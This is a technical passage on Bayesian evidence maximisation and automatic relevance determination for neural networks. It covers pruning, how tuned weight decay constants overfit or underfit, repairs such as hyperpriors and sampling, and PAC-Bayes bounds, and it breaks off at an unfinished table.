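The results on real data were inconclusive. Beam and colleagues looked for genetic markers that distinguish active from latent tuberculosis, using 16,925 markers from 104 people. Sampling took about 20 hours. The top marker had a probability of only 0.52 of being more relevant than the baseline, and the second most significant marker from an earlier analysis of the same data ranked 31st. The top five markers were on the same chromosomes as regions that another study had linked to tuberculosis, but 10 to 50 million DNA letters away, which is weak support. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to tell which markers would be confirmed in a larger study.

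### One constant for every weight

ARD's grouping can also help to make a trained network smaller. Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, gave every weight its own constant, potentially millions in one network, and adjusted the constants during training by following the gradient of the evidence. They used a diagonal curvature matrix, which keeps the computation manageable. After training, they deleted the weights with the lowest values of

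$$A_{ii}\,w_i^2=(\lambda_i+\alpha_i)\,w_i^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the data's curvature for weight $i$. This score has a simple meaning if the constants have settled. The ARD update then gives $w_i^2=\gamma_i/\alpha_i$, and with diagonal curvature $\gamma_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha_i)$, so the score equals $\lambda_i/\alpha_i$. In the idealised case used to derive the switching rule, with one weight per group, this is $d_i^2-1$, the amount by which the squared measurement exceeds the threshold for keeping the weight. Pruning therefore starts with the weights that ARD came closest to switching off.

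The table shows the accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 after pruning, with no further training. "By size" means deleting the weights closest to zero, and "by score" means using the formula above to choose which weights to delete.

| Weights deleted | Ordinary training, by size | Evidence, by size | Ordinary training, by score | Evidence, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.2% | 91.6% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
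| 90% | 61.6% | 89.2% | 64.1% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 32.9% | 81.8% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 16.1% | 41.8% | 17.3% | 66.3% |

Removing 95 per cent of the weights barely reduced the accuracy of the network trained with the evidence framework, but it made the network from ordinary training nearly useless. Most of this difference comes from the training method, since changing the pruning rule improves an ordinary network only slightly. Retraining the pruned networks recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the ordinary network remained less accurate.

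Before pruning, the two kinds of training gave comparable accuracy, so the result is not evidence that separate constants reduced overfitting. But ordinary training left useful information spread over many weights, while evidence maximisation pushed most weights so close to zero that they no longer mattered.

Dhahri and colleagues also compared different ways of grouping the weights, which most applications of ARD do not do. They used the evidence to set either a single weight decay constant for the whole network, one per layer, one per unit or one per weight. Constants per unit and per weight worked best when few weights remained, so at least part of the benefit came from having separate constants, not just from using the evidence.

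Deleting scattered weights saves little time on ordinary hardware, which handles whole blocks of numbers at once. To delete entire units, Dhahri and colleagues gave each unit a constant and set each weight's penalty to the product of the constants of the two units it connects. On a small image network, this reduced computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20 with a small loss of accuracy. Training with the evidence takes longer than ordinary training, so the extra time is worthwhile mainly for a network that will run many times.

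## When the constants themselves overfit, and how to repair it

Maximising the evidence averages over the weights, but it fits the weight decay constants to the training data and then treats them as known. This does little harm with one constant, but fitting several hundred makes it much easier to fit noise.

### Why many constants can fit noise

MacKay warned in his paper on the energy competition that the joint maximum over many hyperparameters can be unrepresentative of the whole distribution. He maximized anyway because he expected the relevances of the inputs to be roughly independent. In that case, the joint maximum is the set of separate maxima, and each is a reasonable summary of its own hyperparameter.

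With many inputs, independence is not enough. Suppose the idealised linear case now has 1,000 irrelevant inputs, each with one weight whose true value is zero. The data give an independent measurement of each weight, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the expected sum of squared errors in the fitted weights when the weights share constants in groups of different sizes.

| Constants fitted | Inputs per constant | Total squared error |
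|---|---|---|
| None (no weight decay) | – | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 66 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1 |

Separate constants remove two thirds of the error, but a single constant removes nearly all of it. Each separate constant is a reasonable estimate on its own, but the small errors add up. The maximum evidence can't be used to detect this problem, because it rises when the constants fit noise. With 1,000 constants, the maximum log evidence is on average 120 higher than at the correct setting, a factor of $10^{52}$, entirely because of noise. Averaging over the constants would apply an Occam factor to them too, and the model with separate constants would then have the lower log evidence on average.

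When some inputs matter, the size of their weights determines whether a single shared constant is still better than separate ones. If ten of the 1,000 true weights are 5, the shared constant gives a total error of about 200, against 340 for separate constants. If those ten weights are 10, the shared constant halves their estimates and its error rises to 500, while the error with separate constants stays at 340. MacKay's networks had 28 constants and about 730 training records, so his risk of overfitting the constants was much lower than it would be for someone with thousands of inputs and a few dozen cases.

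### Removing too many inputs

Qi, Minka and colleagues (2004), in *Predictive Automatic Relevance Determination by Expectation Propagation*, showed that ARD can overfit by choosing a model that is too simple. Their smallest example has two inputs and two classes. One class lies where both inputs are positive and the other where both are negative, so every line through the origin with a negative slope separates them. Averaging over all such lines gives the diagonal, which is the sensible choice, but ARD gives a horizontal line, which ignores one input.

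Suppose the classifier is a hard threshold, so the evidence is the prior probability that the weights classify every training case correctly. With both inputs in the model, both weights must be positive, which has probability 1/4. With one input, only one weight must be positive, which has probability 1/2. Dropping an input therefore doubles the evidence, although the data give no reason to ignore it.

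Qi and colleagues point out that overfitting the constants is milder than overfitting the weights. If each constant can only be very large or very small, choosing the constants for $d$ inputs means picking one of $2^d$ subsets, which uses at most $d$ bits of information from the data. But one of their problems had 7,129 inputs and only 36 training cases, whose two-class labels carry at most 36 bits.

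That problem was to distinguish two types of leukaemia by gene activity, and a second was to distinguish colon tumours from normal tissue. Qi and colleagues split each data set at random 100 times. They compared two ways of choosing among the models that ARD passed through during training, by highest evidence and by lowest estimated prediction error. The error rates below come from their average counts of test errors.

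| Data | Inputs | Training cases | Inputs kept, highest evidence | Test error | Inputs kept, lowest predicted error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 7,129 | 36 | 3 | 10.7% | 514 | 7.8% |
| Colon | 2,000 | 50 | 8 | 21.2% | 157 | 13.6% |

In an artificial problem with 30 training cases and 200 inputs, ten of them useful, the inputs ARD selected could be checked against the truth. In a typical run, the training error was zero throughout and the log evidence kept rising, while the test error fell and then rose. ARD ended with fewer inputs than the ten useful ones.

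Even so, on both gene data sets, removing inputs by the evidence did better than keeping them all, although it removed too many. On two other medical data sets, Qi and colleagues used ARD to select training examples instead of inputs, as in the relevance vector machine, and the two criteria gave almost the same error. One of those models began with 101 constants for 100 training cases, so having many constants does not always cause trouble.

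### Thirteen comparisons with a single constant

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared Gaussian process classifiers that have one width for all the inputs with classifiers that have a separate width for each, a comparison most studies of ARD leave out. They trained both kinds on thirteen benchmark problems, set the widths by maximising the evidence, and repeated everything on 100 random splits (20 for the two largest data sets). The table shows seven of the thirteen problems.

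| Data set | Inputs | Training cases | Test error, one width | Test error, ARD | Gain in log evidence from ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 13 | 170 | 16.7% | 19.8% | 5.7 |
| Ringnorm | 20 | 400 | 4.4% | 8.6% | 29.9 |
| Twonorm | 20 | 400 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 3.9 |
| Waveform | 21 | 400 | 10.1% | 11.4% | 14.7 |
| German | 20 | 700 | 23.4% | 23.8% | 13.1 |
| Splice | 60 | 1,000 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 122.7 |
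| Image | 18 | 1,300 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 81.2 |

ARD raised the average evidence on all thirteen problems but lowered the test error on only four. On ringnorm, it doubled the error while increasing the evidence by a factor of $10^{13}$. The ARD model includes the single-width model as a special case, so in principle it could always have done as well. Ringnorm and twonorm are artificial problems in which every input is equally informative, so a single width is exactly right and ARD can only add noise. ARD helped most on splice and image, which had the most training cases. Splice also had the most inputs, so the number of constants matters less than whether there are enough data to determine them and whether the inputs differ in how informative they are.

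Cross-validation does not avoid the problem. Cawley and Talbot ran the same comparison with kernel ridge regression, a penalised linear fit based on similarities between data points, and chose the widths by minimising the leave-one-out error. ARD was significantly better on one problem and significantly worse on most. ARD raised the average test error over the thirteen problems by 1.1 percentage points with constants chosen by leave-one-out error, and by 0.6 points with constants chosen by the evidence. The two experiments used different classifiers, so they only weakly support the evidence as the safer criterion, but they give no reason to replace the evidence with cross-validation when there are many constants.

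This kind of overfitting can occur with only a few constants. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 data sets of 64 points each from a known distribution with two inputs and tuned three constants by four-fold cross-validation. The cross-validation error fell steadily, but the true error, averaged over the data sets, reached its minimum after 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

They attribute this to the variance of the criterion. A criterion that is right on average over many data sets can still have its minimum in the wrong place on any one of them, so a biased criterion that varies less from sample to sample can be a better guide. This applies to the evidence too, because it depends on a finite sample.

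### Hyperparameters that can copy the data

A weight-decay constant sets only the width of a prior centred on zero, but other hyperparameters can overfit much more severely. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) fitted a Gaussian process whose prior mean was a small neural network trained by maximising the evidence. The mean followed the noise in the training points, and the predictions elsewhere were wrong and overconfident. The prior mean does not enter the Occam factor, so the evidence did not penalise the network's complexity. In the extreme case, a prior concentrated on one badly overfitted function would have very high evidence.

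Deep kernel learning, a practical method, has a similar weakness. A neural network transforms the inputs, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from the result. All the network's weights are chosen by maximizing the evidence, so every weight is a hyperparameter. Lotfi and colleagues credit Ober and colleagues (2021) with showing that this method can overfit because it ignores uncertainty in the hyperparameters.

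The formula for the evidence shows how this can happen. For $N$ targets $\mathbf y$ with prior covariance $\mathbf K$, including the noise,

$$\ln P(\mathbf y)=-\tfrac12\mathbf y^{\mathsf T}\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y-\tfrac12\ln\det\mathbf K-\tfrac N2\ln2\pi$$

If one can multiply $\mathbf K$ by any constant, the best choice makes the first term equal to $-N/2$, whatever the network does. Further gains come only from shrinking the determinant, which the network can do by mapping training points close together, so that the prior treats their outputs as strongly correlated. With enough weights, it can find correlations that fit the training targets but fail on new ones.

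By comparison, ARD is well protected against overfitting, because its constants can shrink weights or let them grow but cannot move the prior towards a particular fitted function.

### When the evidence underfits

Lotfi and colleagues also describe the opposite error. By the rules of probability, the log evidence is a sum of predictions made one at a time:

$$\ln P(D)=\sum_{n=1}^N\ln P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

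The last terms measure how well the model predicts given nearly all the data, which is what matters for new cases. But the first terms, which measure how well it predicts given almost no data, count just as much.

For example, suppose we estimate an unknown mean near zero from 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation 1. One model gives the mean a prior standard deviation of 1, and the other gives it 100. Their final estimates differ by 1 per cent, so the choice of prior makes almost no difference to later predictions. But the evidence is about 100 times lower for the model with the vague prior, mostly because it predicts the first measurement very poorly.

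Choosing the model with the higher evidence can also mean choosing the one that predicts worse. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies and compared a model that included all nine with one that included only three. The larger model predicted better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. The larger model already predicted better after about 50 data points, but its evidence stayed lower until there were 297.

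Both models used a prior standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, but the true coefficients became much smaller at higher frequencies. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that matched this pattern, its evidence rose. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to rank models by evidence under a careless prior, but a weaker objection to tuning the prior, since tuning a separate constant for each frequency might have recovered the pattern.

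Lotfi and colleagues' results for networks fit this reading. They ranked 25 image networks by the Laplace approximation to the evidence, following the set-up of Immer and colleagues. With a fixed weight-decay constant of 100, higher evidence went with higher test accuracy. As they lowered the constant, the correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy hardly changed. Tuning the constants made the correlation positive again, and separate constants for each layer did better than one for the whole network. With a single tuned constant, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks. They conclude that no general rule gives the number of constants needed.

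The Laplace approximation also biases the evidence towards heavy weight decay. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose data depend on $\sin(w)$, so equally good values of $w$ recur every $2\pi$. A wider prior covers more good values as well as more bad ones, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation counts only one peak, so the computed evidence keeps falling as the prior widens.

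Ignoring uncertainty in a constant can also cause underfitting. When Lotfi and colleagues generated data from a Gaussian process with a lengthscale of 4, maximising the evidence gave lengthscales that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points. The fitted functions were therefore too smooth.

### Losing a weak but useful input

ARD can also lose a useful input because of the order in which the network learns. Early in training, the network has not yet fitted the strong inputs, so their effects count as noise and the estimated noise level is too high. A weak input can look irrelevant while the noise estimate is inflated.

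Suppose a weak input has one weight, measured from the data as 2 with a true noise level of 1. The measurement is above the threshold, and the right constant is 1/3. But if the estimated noise level is 3 during the first rounds, the same measurement is only two thirds of a standard deviation from zero. The ARD update then multiplies the constant by at least 2.25 in each round. A constant that starts at 1 reaches about 4,000 after ten rounds.

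Once the strong inputs are in place and the noise estimate has fallen to 1, each update divides a large constant by about four. Its input recovers after eight or nine rounds, unless the program has deleted it. Many programs permanently delete an input when its constant passes a limit such as 1,000.

Recovery is less certain in a network because the hidden units may have already settled into a fit without the weak input. If that input acts only in combination with others, no small change in its weights improves the fit. Training to convergence before the first update helps, as does holding the noise precision steady for the first few rounds and keeping weak inputs in the model until the end. One can also test a rejected input by resetting its constant to a small value and continuing to train.

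### Warning signs

The clearest sign that the constants are overfitting is that validation error rises along with the evidence. Both are worth recording after every update of the constants, because the final values alone do not show whether the network passed through a better setting. Training error does not help, since it was zero throughout the runs of Qi and colleagues.

Another sign of overfitting is that relevances change between random starts or between random halves of the data. In the energy competition, MacKay reset the constants of trained networks to their default values and continued training under ARD. Some of the networks moved to a new optimum with a different validation error. Changes among strongly correlated inputs are less worrying if the predictions stay the same.

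Even when ARD works correctly, nearly half of the irrelevant inputs survive with small weights, so one surviving dummy input does not show that the constants have overfit. It is a warning sign if a dummy has a $\gamma_c$ as high as those of inputs known to matter, or if a large majority of the dummies survive.

A broader test is to shuffle the targets across the rows of the data. No input can then be relevant, so any gain in evidence from using separate constants instead of a shared one comes from noise. If the gain on the real data is not much larger than the gains on several shuffled copies, the data do not support separate constants.

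The model's error bars provide another check. They predict the average squared error on new cases as the sum of the noise variance $1/\beta$ and the variance from uncertainty in the weights. If the average squared error on validation data is twice the predicted value, the constants may have fitted noise. A wrong noise model or a shift between the training and validation data would have the same effect, so the discrepancy is a reason to check the whole model.

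### Choosing a repair

The available repairs differ greatly in cost.

| Repair | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer groups | None | Useful inputs shrink if they share a constant with useless ones |
| Hyperprior on the constants | Almost none | Someone has to choose its strength |
| Early stopping by predicted error | Little, with a leave-one-out formula | The estimate can itself overfit |
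| Sampling the constants | Often many times that of ordinary training | Slow, and gives no short list of inputs |

The natural first step is to use fewer constants, since a single width had lower error than one width per input on nine of the thirteen problems in Cawley and Talbot's benchmark. Inputs can also share constants in groups. In a forecasting problem, the delayed copies of the temperature could share one constant and the calendar inputs another. In the calculation with 1,000 irrelevant inputs, groups of ten reduced the error from 333 to 66. The grouping should come from knowledge of the problem, because choosing it by the evidence would bring back the overfitting. Cawley and Talbot also suggest training the kernel's widths as ordinary parameters, with one regularisation constant over all of them.

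**Hyperpriors.** A hyperprior adds a term to the log evidence that penalises unlikely values of the constants. One useful form keeps them near a common value $\alpha_0$:

$$-\sum_c\frac{(\ln\alpha_c-\ln\alpha_0)^2}{2\tau^2}$$

A very small $\tau$ forces all the constants to be equal, and a very large one gives ordinary ARD. With an intermediate $\tau$, each constant moves away from the common value only as far as the data justify. The evidence determines $\ln\alpha_c$ to within about $\sqrt{2/\gamma_c}$, so for an input with $\gamma_c=2$ and $\tau=1$, the constant lies halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the common value and the value that the evidence alone would give. If those values are 100 and 1, the constant becomes 10. With $\gamma_c=8$ and the other values unchanged, it becomes 2.5.

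Cawley and Talbot say their 2007 work showed that penalising the selection criterion in this general way reduces overfitting to some extent. The method still produces a single setting of the constants, so it ignores the remaining uncertainty. Someone also has to choose $\tau$, but one number is much easier to check on held-out data than hundreds.

**Early stopping by predicted error.** Qi and colleagues let ARD run until it converged, then went back to the model with the lowest estimated leave-one-out error. They estimated this error with expectation propagation, which replaces each training case's contribution to the posterior with a Gaussian factor. Dividing out one factor gives an approximate posterior without that case, so the estimate needs no retraining. *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparse Priors* (2013) applies the same approximation to neural networks, using either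 ARD priors or a Laplace prior with one shared scale.

With the Laplace approximation, a similar estimate for regression comes from quantities that the evidence calculation already provides. For the linearised network, with the constants held fixed, the error on case $n$ when one leaves it out is

$$\frac{y_n-t_n}{1-h_n},\qquad h_n=\beta\,\mathbf g_n^{\mathsf T}\mathbf A^{-1}\mathbf g_n$$

The values $h_n$ add up to $\gamma$. With 100 cases and $\gamma=20$, the average $h_n$ is 0.2, so a typical left-out error is 25 per cent larger than the training error.

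This method succeeded where Cawley and Talbot's minimisation of a leave-one-out error made ARD overfit, because it chose between far fewer settings. Qi and colleagues used predicted error to pick one model from a few dozen along a single path, whereas Cawley and Talbot minimised the error over every constant at once, which leaves far more room to fit noise. Predicted error therefore works well for deciding when to stop but poorly for setting each constant. It is also too optimistic as a final measure of performance, because the constants were set using the case that the formula leaves out.

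Lotfi and colleagues propose a related criterion, the conditional evidence, which keeps only the terms in the sum of sequential predictions that come after the model has seen most of the data. In deep kernel learning, dropping the terms for the first 90 per cent of the data gave better predictions than the full evidence when data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the data grew. They expect the conditional evidence to correct underfitting but not overfitting, since it still fits the hyperparameters to the remaining terms.

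Kirsch (2023) replied in *Bayesian Model Selection* that the conditional evidence can also choose the wrong model. It averages over the last part of the learning curve, so a model that learns quickly and then stops improving can score higher than one that starts badly but predicts better by the end. Kirsch showed this on a simple binary regression task and noted that avoiding it can take a lot of data. The criterion is worth trying when there is little data and the prior is vague, but its choice still needs to be checked on separate data.

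**Sampling the weights and constants.** Neal's approach avoids choosing a single value for any constant. It alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, it draws each constant at random from its distribution given those weights. If the hyperprior is a gamma distribution with shape $s$ and rate $r$, and input $c$ has $h$ weights, that distribution is again a gamma:

$$\alpha_c\sim\text{Gamma}\Big(s+\tfrac h2,\;\;r+\tfrac12\sum_jw_{jc}^2\Big)$$

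The method then holds the constants fixed and updates the weights. It treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and follows its motion over the surface $M$ for several steps. It accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the samples distributed according to the posterior. To make predictions, it averages over many sampled networks, each with its own constants.

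The next table gives the fraction of the measured weights that remains after shrinkage, for an input with eight weights in the idealised case. Here $\sum d_i^2$ is the sum of the input's squared measurements. Under the hyperprior, the fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| $\sum d_i^2$ | Maximising the evidence | Averaging over the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
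| 6.4 | 0 | 0.25 |

Averaging never removes an input completely, so weak but useful inputs keep some influence, and so do useless ones. For the 1,000 irrelevant inputs, averaging over each constant separately under this hyperprior lowers the total error only from 333 to about 260. A larger gain requires the estimate of each constant to depend on the others, for example by sampling $\alpha_0$ in the hyperprior above along with everything else. If most inputs are useless, $\alpha_0$ then rises and shrinks the weights of the doubtful inputs further.

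Neal's course notes at the University of Toronto describe a less computationally demanding version for models that are linear in their weights. It samples only the constants and averages over the weights exactly, which requires a matrix computation for every sample. Sampling the weights too avoids the matrix computations but gives up the exact average.

The best practical support for sampling with ARD priors is Neal and Zhang's win in the NIPS 2003 challenge. The challenge did not compare sampling and evidence maximisation on the same networks, so we can't tell from it how much the sampling contributed. Cawley and Talbot recommend averaging over the constants for very small data sets, where overfitting is worst and the computation is most manageable.

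### Keeping a test set out of the selection

All these repairs use data to make choices, so testing the final network on the same data does not give a fair measure of its performance. Cawley and Talbot found that the bias from reusing the selection data can be much larger than the differences between competing algorithms. The bias also favours the methods that overfit most during selection, so a biased test can rank them above better ones.

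Their remedy is to treat selection as part of training and repeat all of it for every split of the data before computing the error on the part left out. Selection includes choosing the groups, the hyperprior and the stopping point, and any preliminary screening of inputs. With ten outer splits, evidence maximisation needs ten training runs, whereas nested cross-validation with ten inner splits and 20 candidate settings needs 2,000.

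The validation set must also be large enough. Cawley and Talbot trained classifiers on a fixed set of 256 points and chose two constants using different random validation sets of 64 points. Depending on the validation set, the result ranged from severe underfitting to severe overfitting. With 256 validation points, the choices clustered much more closely around the best setting. If there are too few data for that, repeated splits at least show how much the result depends on which cases are held out.

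## What theory guarantees about new data, and what it does not

A test set measures directly how well a network does on new cases. Two theoretical arguments instead connect performance on new cases with the evidence, which is computed from the training data alone. The first is that the log evidence is a sum of scores for predictions, and the second is that the evidence appears in an upper bound on expected error. Both arguments are exact when the weight decay constants are fixed before anyone sees the data. When the constants are chosen using the data, the firmest results cover only linear models.

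### The evidence as a sum of predictions

The sequential form of the log evidence, $\sum_n\ln P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$, follows from the product rule of probability, so the total does not depend on the order of the data. This can be checked in the one-weight model with $\alpha=1/8$, $\beta=1$ and two observations, 3 and 2. Before any data, the predictive distribution has mean 0 and variance 9. After the 3, it has mean 2.67 and variance 1.89.

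| Order | Log score, no data seen | Log score, one point seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 2 | −2.52 | −1.35 | −3.87 |
| 2, then 3 | −2.24 | −1.63 | −3.87 |
| Average | −2.38 | −1.49 | −3.87 |

The −1.49 in the bottom row is also the leave-one-out cross-validation score, because it averages the predictions of each point from the other. The −2.38 is the score with both points left out. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that this holds for any number of points. If $S(p)$ is the average log probability of a left-out point, taken over every way of leaving out $p$ of the $N$ points, then

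$$\ln P(D)=\sum_{p=1}^{N}S(p)$$

A dataset of 30 points has about a billion subsets that could be held out, and the evidence accounts for all of them in a single integral.

The identity depends on scoring predictions by log probability. Squared errors in the example add up to 9.4 in one order and 5.5 in the other. Fong and Holmes also proved that, for a model updated by Bayes' theorem, log probability is the only score of its kind whose total never depends on the order. For the four widgets, leave-one-out squared error could not be used to choose $\alpha$, because every prediction was zero. The leave-one-out log score can be, because it also depends on the predicted spread, and here it equals the log evidence divided by four.

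Ordinary cross-validation uses a single value of $p$, the number of points held out. With 100 data points, leave-one-out is one of the hundred terms in the sum, and ten-fold cross-validation roughly corresponds to the term for $p=10$. A tenth of the terms in the evidence come from models trained on, on average, less than 5 per cent of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to use validation sets as large as the whole data set.

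Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line with slope 0.5, adding unit noise. They compared the log evidence for constant, linear and quadratic models under three prior variances for the slope and curvature.

| Prior variance | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.8 | −155.6 | −156.1 |
| 1 | −158.8 | −156.3 | −157.8 |
| 10,000 | −158.8 | −160.8 | −166.9 |

Under the vaguest prior, the evidence is highest for the constant model, which is the wrong choice. The straight-line model scored best under all three priors when the comparison counted only predictions made after the model had seen at least 10 per cent of the data, averaged over random splits. Tuning the prior variance by the evidence, as MacKay's framework does, would also have avoided the mistake. Of the three variances, 0.1 gives the straight-line model its highest evidence, and at that value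 its evidence exceeds that of both rivals.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the sum as a measure of learning speed. A model restricted to functions with the same symmetries as the data needs fewer cases to find the right function, so it predicts the later cases better. They consider this the main reason the evidence is useful for choosing hyperparameters. A substitute that takes less computation adds up the falls in training loss as a network learns. This justification no longer applies to the substitute after the first pass through the data, because the network has by then seen every case on which its loss is measured.

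### What changes when the constants are tuned

Tuning $\alpha$ on the data causes a similar problem. The identity still holds at the chosen value, but each "prediction" of $t_n$ uses a value of $\alpha$ that depends on $t_n$.

For the 1,000 irrelevant weights of the idealised case, tuning a separate constant for each weight inflated the log evidence by about 120. If someone then measures all 1,000 weights again, with fresh noise, the tuned priors give the new measurements a log probability about 47 lower than the correct prior does. With a single constant for all 1,000 weights, the apparent gain and the real loss are each only about 0.25.

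Choosing $\alpha$ again before each new point, using only the earlier points, ensures that no prediction depends on the point it is tested on. The total score then depends on the order of the data, and the constants must be tuned $N$ times. This is hardly worth doing for a single well-determined constant, and a validation set is a simpler check for a model with hundreds of constants.

### A bound on the expected error

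The other link comes from PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") theory. Its theorems give an upper limit on the expected error on new cases. The limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, over the random choice of training data. The theorems hold even if the model is false, provided that the training cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution and that the prior was fixed before anyone saw the training data.

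*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) connects the evidence to the PAC-Bayesian bound. Here the loss on a case is the negative log probability that a network gives to the correct answer. A common form of the bound depends on the sum of the total training loss, averaged over a distribution of weights, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the prior, which measures how far the data have moved it. The Bayesian posterior minimises this sum, and the minimum is exactly $-\ln P(D)$, the negative log evidence.

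In the one-weight example with an observation of 3 and $\alpha=1/8$, the average training loss is 1.42 and the divergence is 1.10. They add up to 2.52, and $e^{-2.52}$ is the evidence of 0.081 found earlier.

If the loss always lies between 0 and $b$, the bound becomes

$$\text{expected loss on new cases}\;\le\;\frac{b}{1-e^{-b}}\Big[1-\big(\delta\,P(D)\big)^{1/N}\Big]$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Higher evidence makes the right-hand side smaller. The left-hand side is the average loss of networks drawn at random from the posterior. Averaging their predicted probabilities before computing the loss can only lower it.

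A smaller upper bound on the error does not always mean a smaller error, because the true error can lie anywhere below the bound. Two priors may lead to almost the same predictions but very different divergences between posterior and prior. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the link between the evidence and the bound, though mathematically correct, does not justify choosing hyperparameters or models by their evidence. The theorem does explain why the evidence is a reasonable compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, without assuming that anyone's prior beliefs are right.

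### The price of choosing the prior

The bound no longer holds as written if the prior depends on the data. The simplest fix is to list $L$ candidate priors in advance and require the bound to hold for all of them at once. This replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/L$, which has the same effect as adding $(\ln L)/N$ to the negative log evidence per training case.

The next table gives this penalty for three cases. In the first two, each constant can take one of ten values. In the third, the leukaemia data of Qi and colleagues, each input is either on or off.

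| Problem | Constants | Training cases | Price per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared constant | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| MacKay's energy networks | 28 | about 730 | 0.09 |
| Leukaemia, one constant per input | 7,129 | 36 | 137 |

For comparison, guessing between two classes with equal probability gives a log loss of 0.69 per case. The penalty for tuning one constant is therefore almost zero, and even the penalty for 28 constants was tolerable with MacKay's data. On the leukaemia data, the penalty is so large that the bound is no tighter than the maximum possible loss.

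Germain and colleagues show that averaging over the candidates gives a tighter bound than picking the best, because the bound then contains the average evidence of the $L$ priors instead of the highest evidence divided by $L$. If three of ten settings have the same evidence and the other seven have almost none, the total penalty falls from $\ln 10=2.3$ to $\ln(10/3)=1.2$. The penalty falls most when the data leave a constant uncertain, which is also when MacKay recommended averaging over it.

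### Whether the bound is useful for a real network

For Immer and colleagues' fully connected network on the MNIST digits, the log evidence computed with Kronecker-factored curvature was −0.158 per image. Replacing every predicted probability $p$ by $0.99p+0.001$ limits the loss to at most 6.9 and lowers the log evidence by at most 0.01 per image. If the evidence value were exact, the bound on the expected loss would be about 1.1.

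A loss of 1.1 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 0.34 for the correct digit. The guarantee would be better than guessing, which gives 0.10, but very loose, since the network's typical probability on the test images was 0.95. With 60,000 images, tuning a constant for each layer adds a negligible amount to the bound.

The weak point of this calculation is that the evidence value is approximate. The diagonal approximation's value of −0.553, from a separately trained network, gives a bound of 3.0, which is worse than the 2.3 for guessing. If an approximation overstates the evidence, the "bound" may even lie below the true error. The theorem allows any distribution of weights, so a calculation can use the Gaussian approximation in place of the exact posterior and directly compute its average training loss and its divergence from the prior. The resulting bound is weaker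 but valid. Lotfi and colleagues point to a series of papers since 2017 that derive PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with randomly drawn weights.

Regression is harder because the loss under Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Germain and colleagues derived a guarantee for this case, but with an extra term that does not shrink as data accumulate. In their test on simulated linear regression with 20 inputs, the term was about 0.14. That small value depended on a prior variance of 0.01 and an assumed noise variance of 2, although the true noise variance was 1/9. With 1,000 weights and a prior variance of 1, their formula would give a term of about 500.

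They also computed older bounds, with the loss cut off at 4. One of them, which is lowest for the ordinary Bayesian posterior, was still 5.8 after a million data points, above that cutoff. Another approaches the true loss, but it became informative only at around 100,000 points, for a model with 20 weights. MacKay had a few hundred points for his networks. In regression problems of that size, these bounds support the form of the evidence but don't help estimate a network's error.

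### Expected squared error with one constant or many

We can calculate the expected error after tuning exactly in the idealised linear case. If $m$ weights share a decay constant and $S=\sum d_i^2$, the switching rule multiplies each measurement $d_i$ by $1-m/S$ when $S>m$, and by zero otherwise.

Stein's risk formula, a standard result for Gaussian measurements, gives the expected total squared error of any estimate $d_i+g_i$ whose adjustments $g_i$ vary continuously with the data:

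$$\mathbb E\Big[m+\sum_i g_i^2+2\sum_i\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial d_i}\Big]$$

When $S>m$, the adjustment is $g_i=-m\,d_i/S$. The squares then add up to $m^2/S$ and the derivatives to $-m^2/S+2m/S$. When $S\le m$, $g_i=-d_i$, the squares add up to $S$ and the derivatives to $-m$. The expected error is therefore the mean of

$$\begin{cases}m-\dfrac{m(m-4)}{S}&\text{if }S>m\\[2ex]S-m&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

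Without weight decay, the expected error is $m$. If $m$ is at least 4, neither line exceeds $m$, so a tuned shared constant does no worse on average than no weight decay. This holds whatever the true weights are, even if the Gaussian prior on them is wrong.

A single weight with its own decay constant has no such guarantee. With $m=1$, the first line becomes $1+3/d^2$, which is always above 1, and the second becomes $d^2-1$. The table gives the resulting expected error for different true weights. Without decay, the expected error is 1.

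| True weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.14 |

The harm is greatest for weights two or three times the size of the noise. Above the threshold, the estimate is $d-1/d$, where $d$ is the measurement. The estimate changes faster than $d$ does, so it magnifies the noise. At $d=1$, it changes twice as fast as $d$.

Now take ten such weights.

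| True weights | No decay | One shared constant | A constant per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
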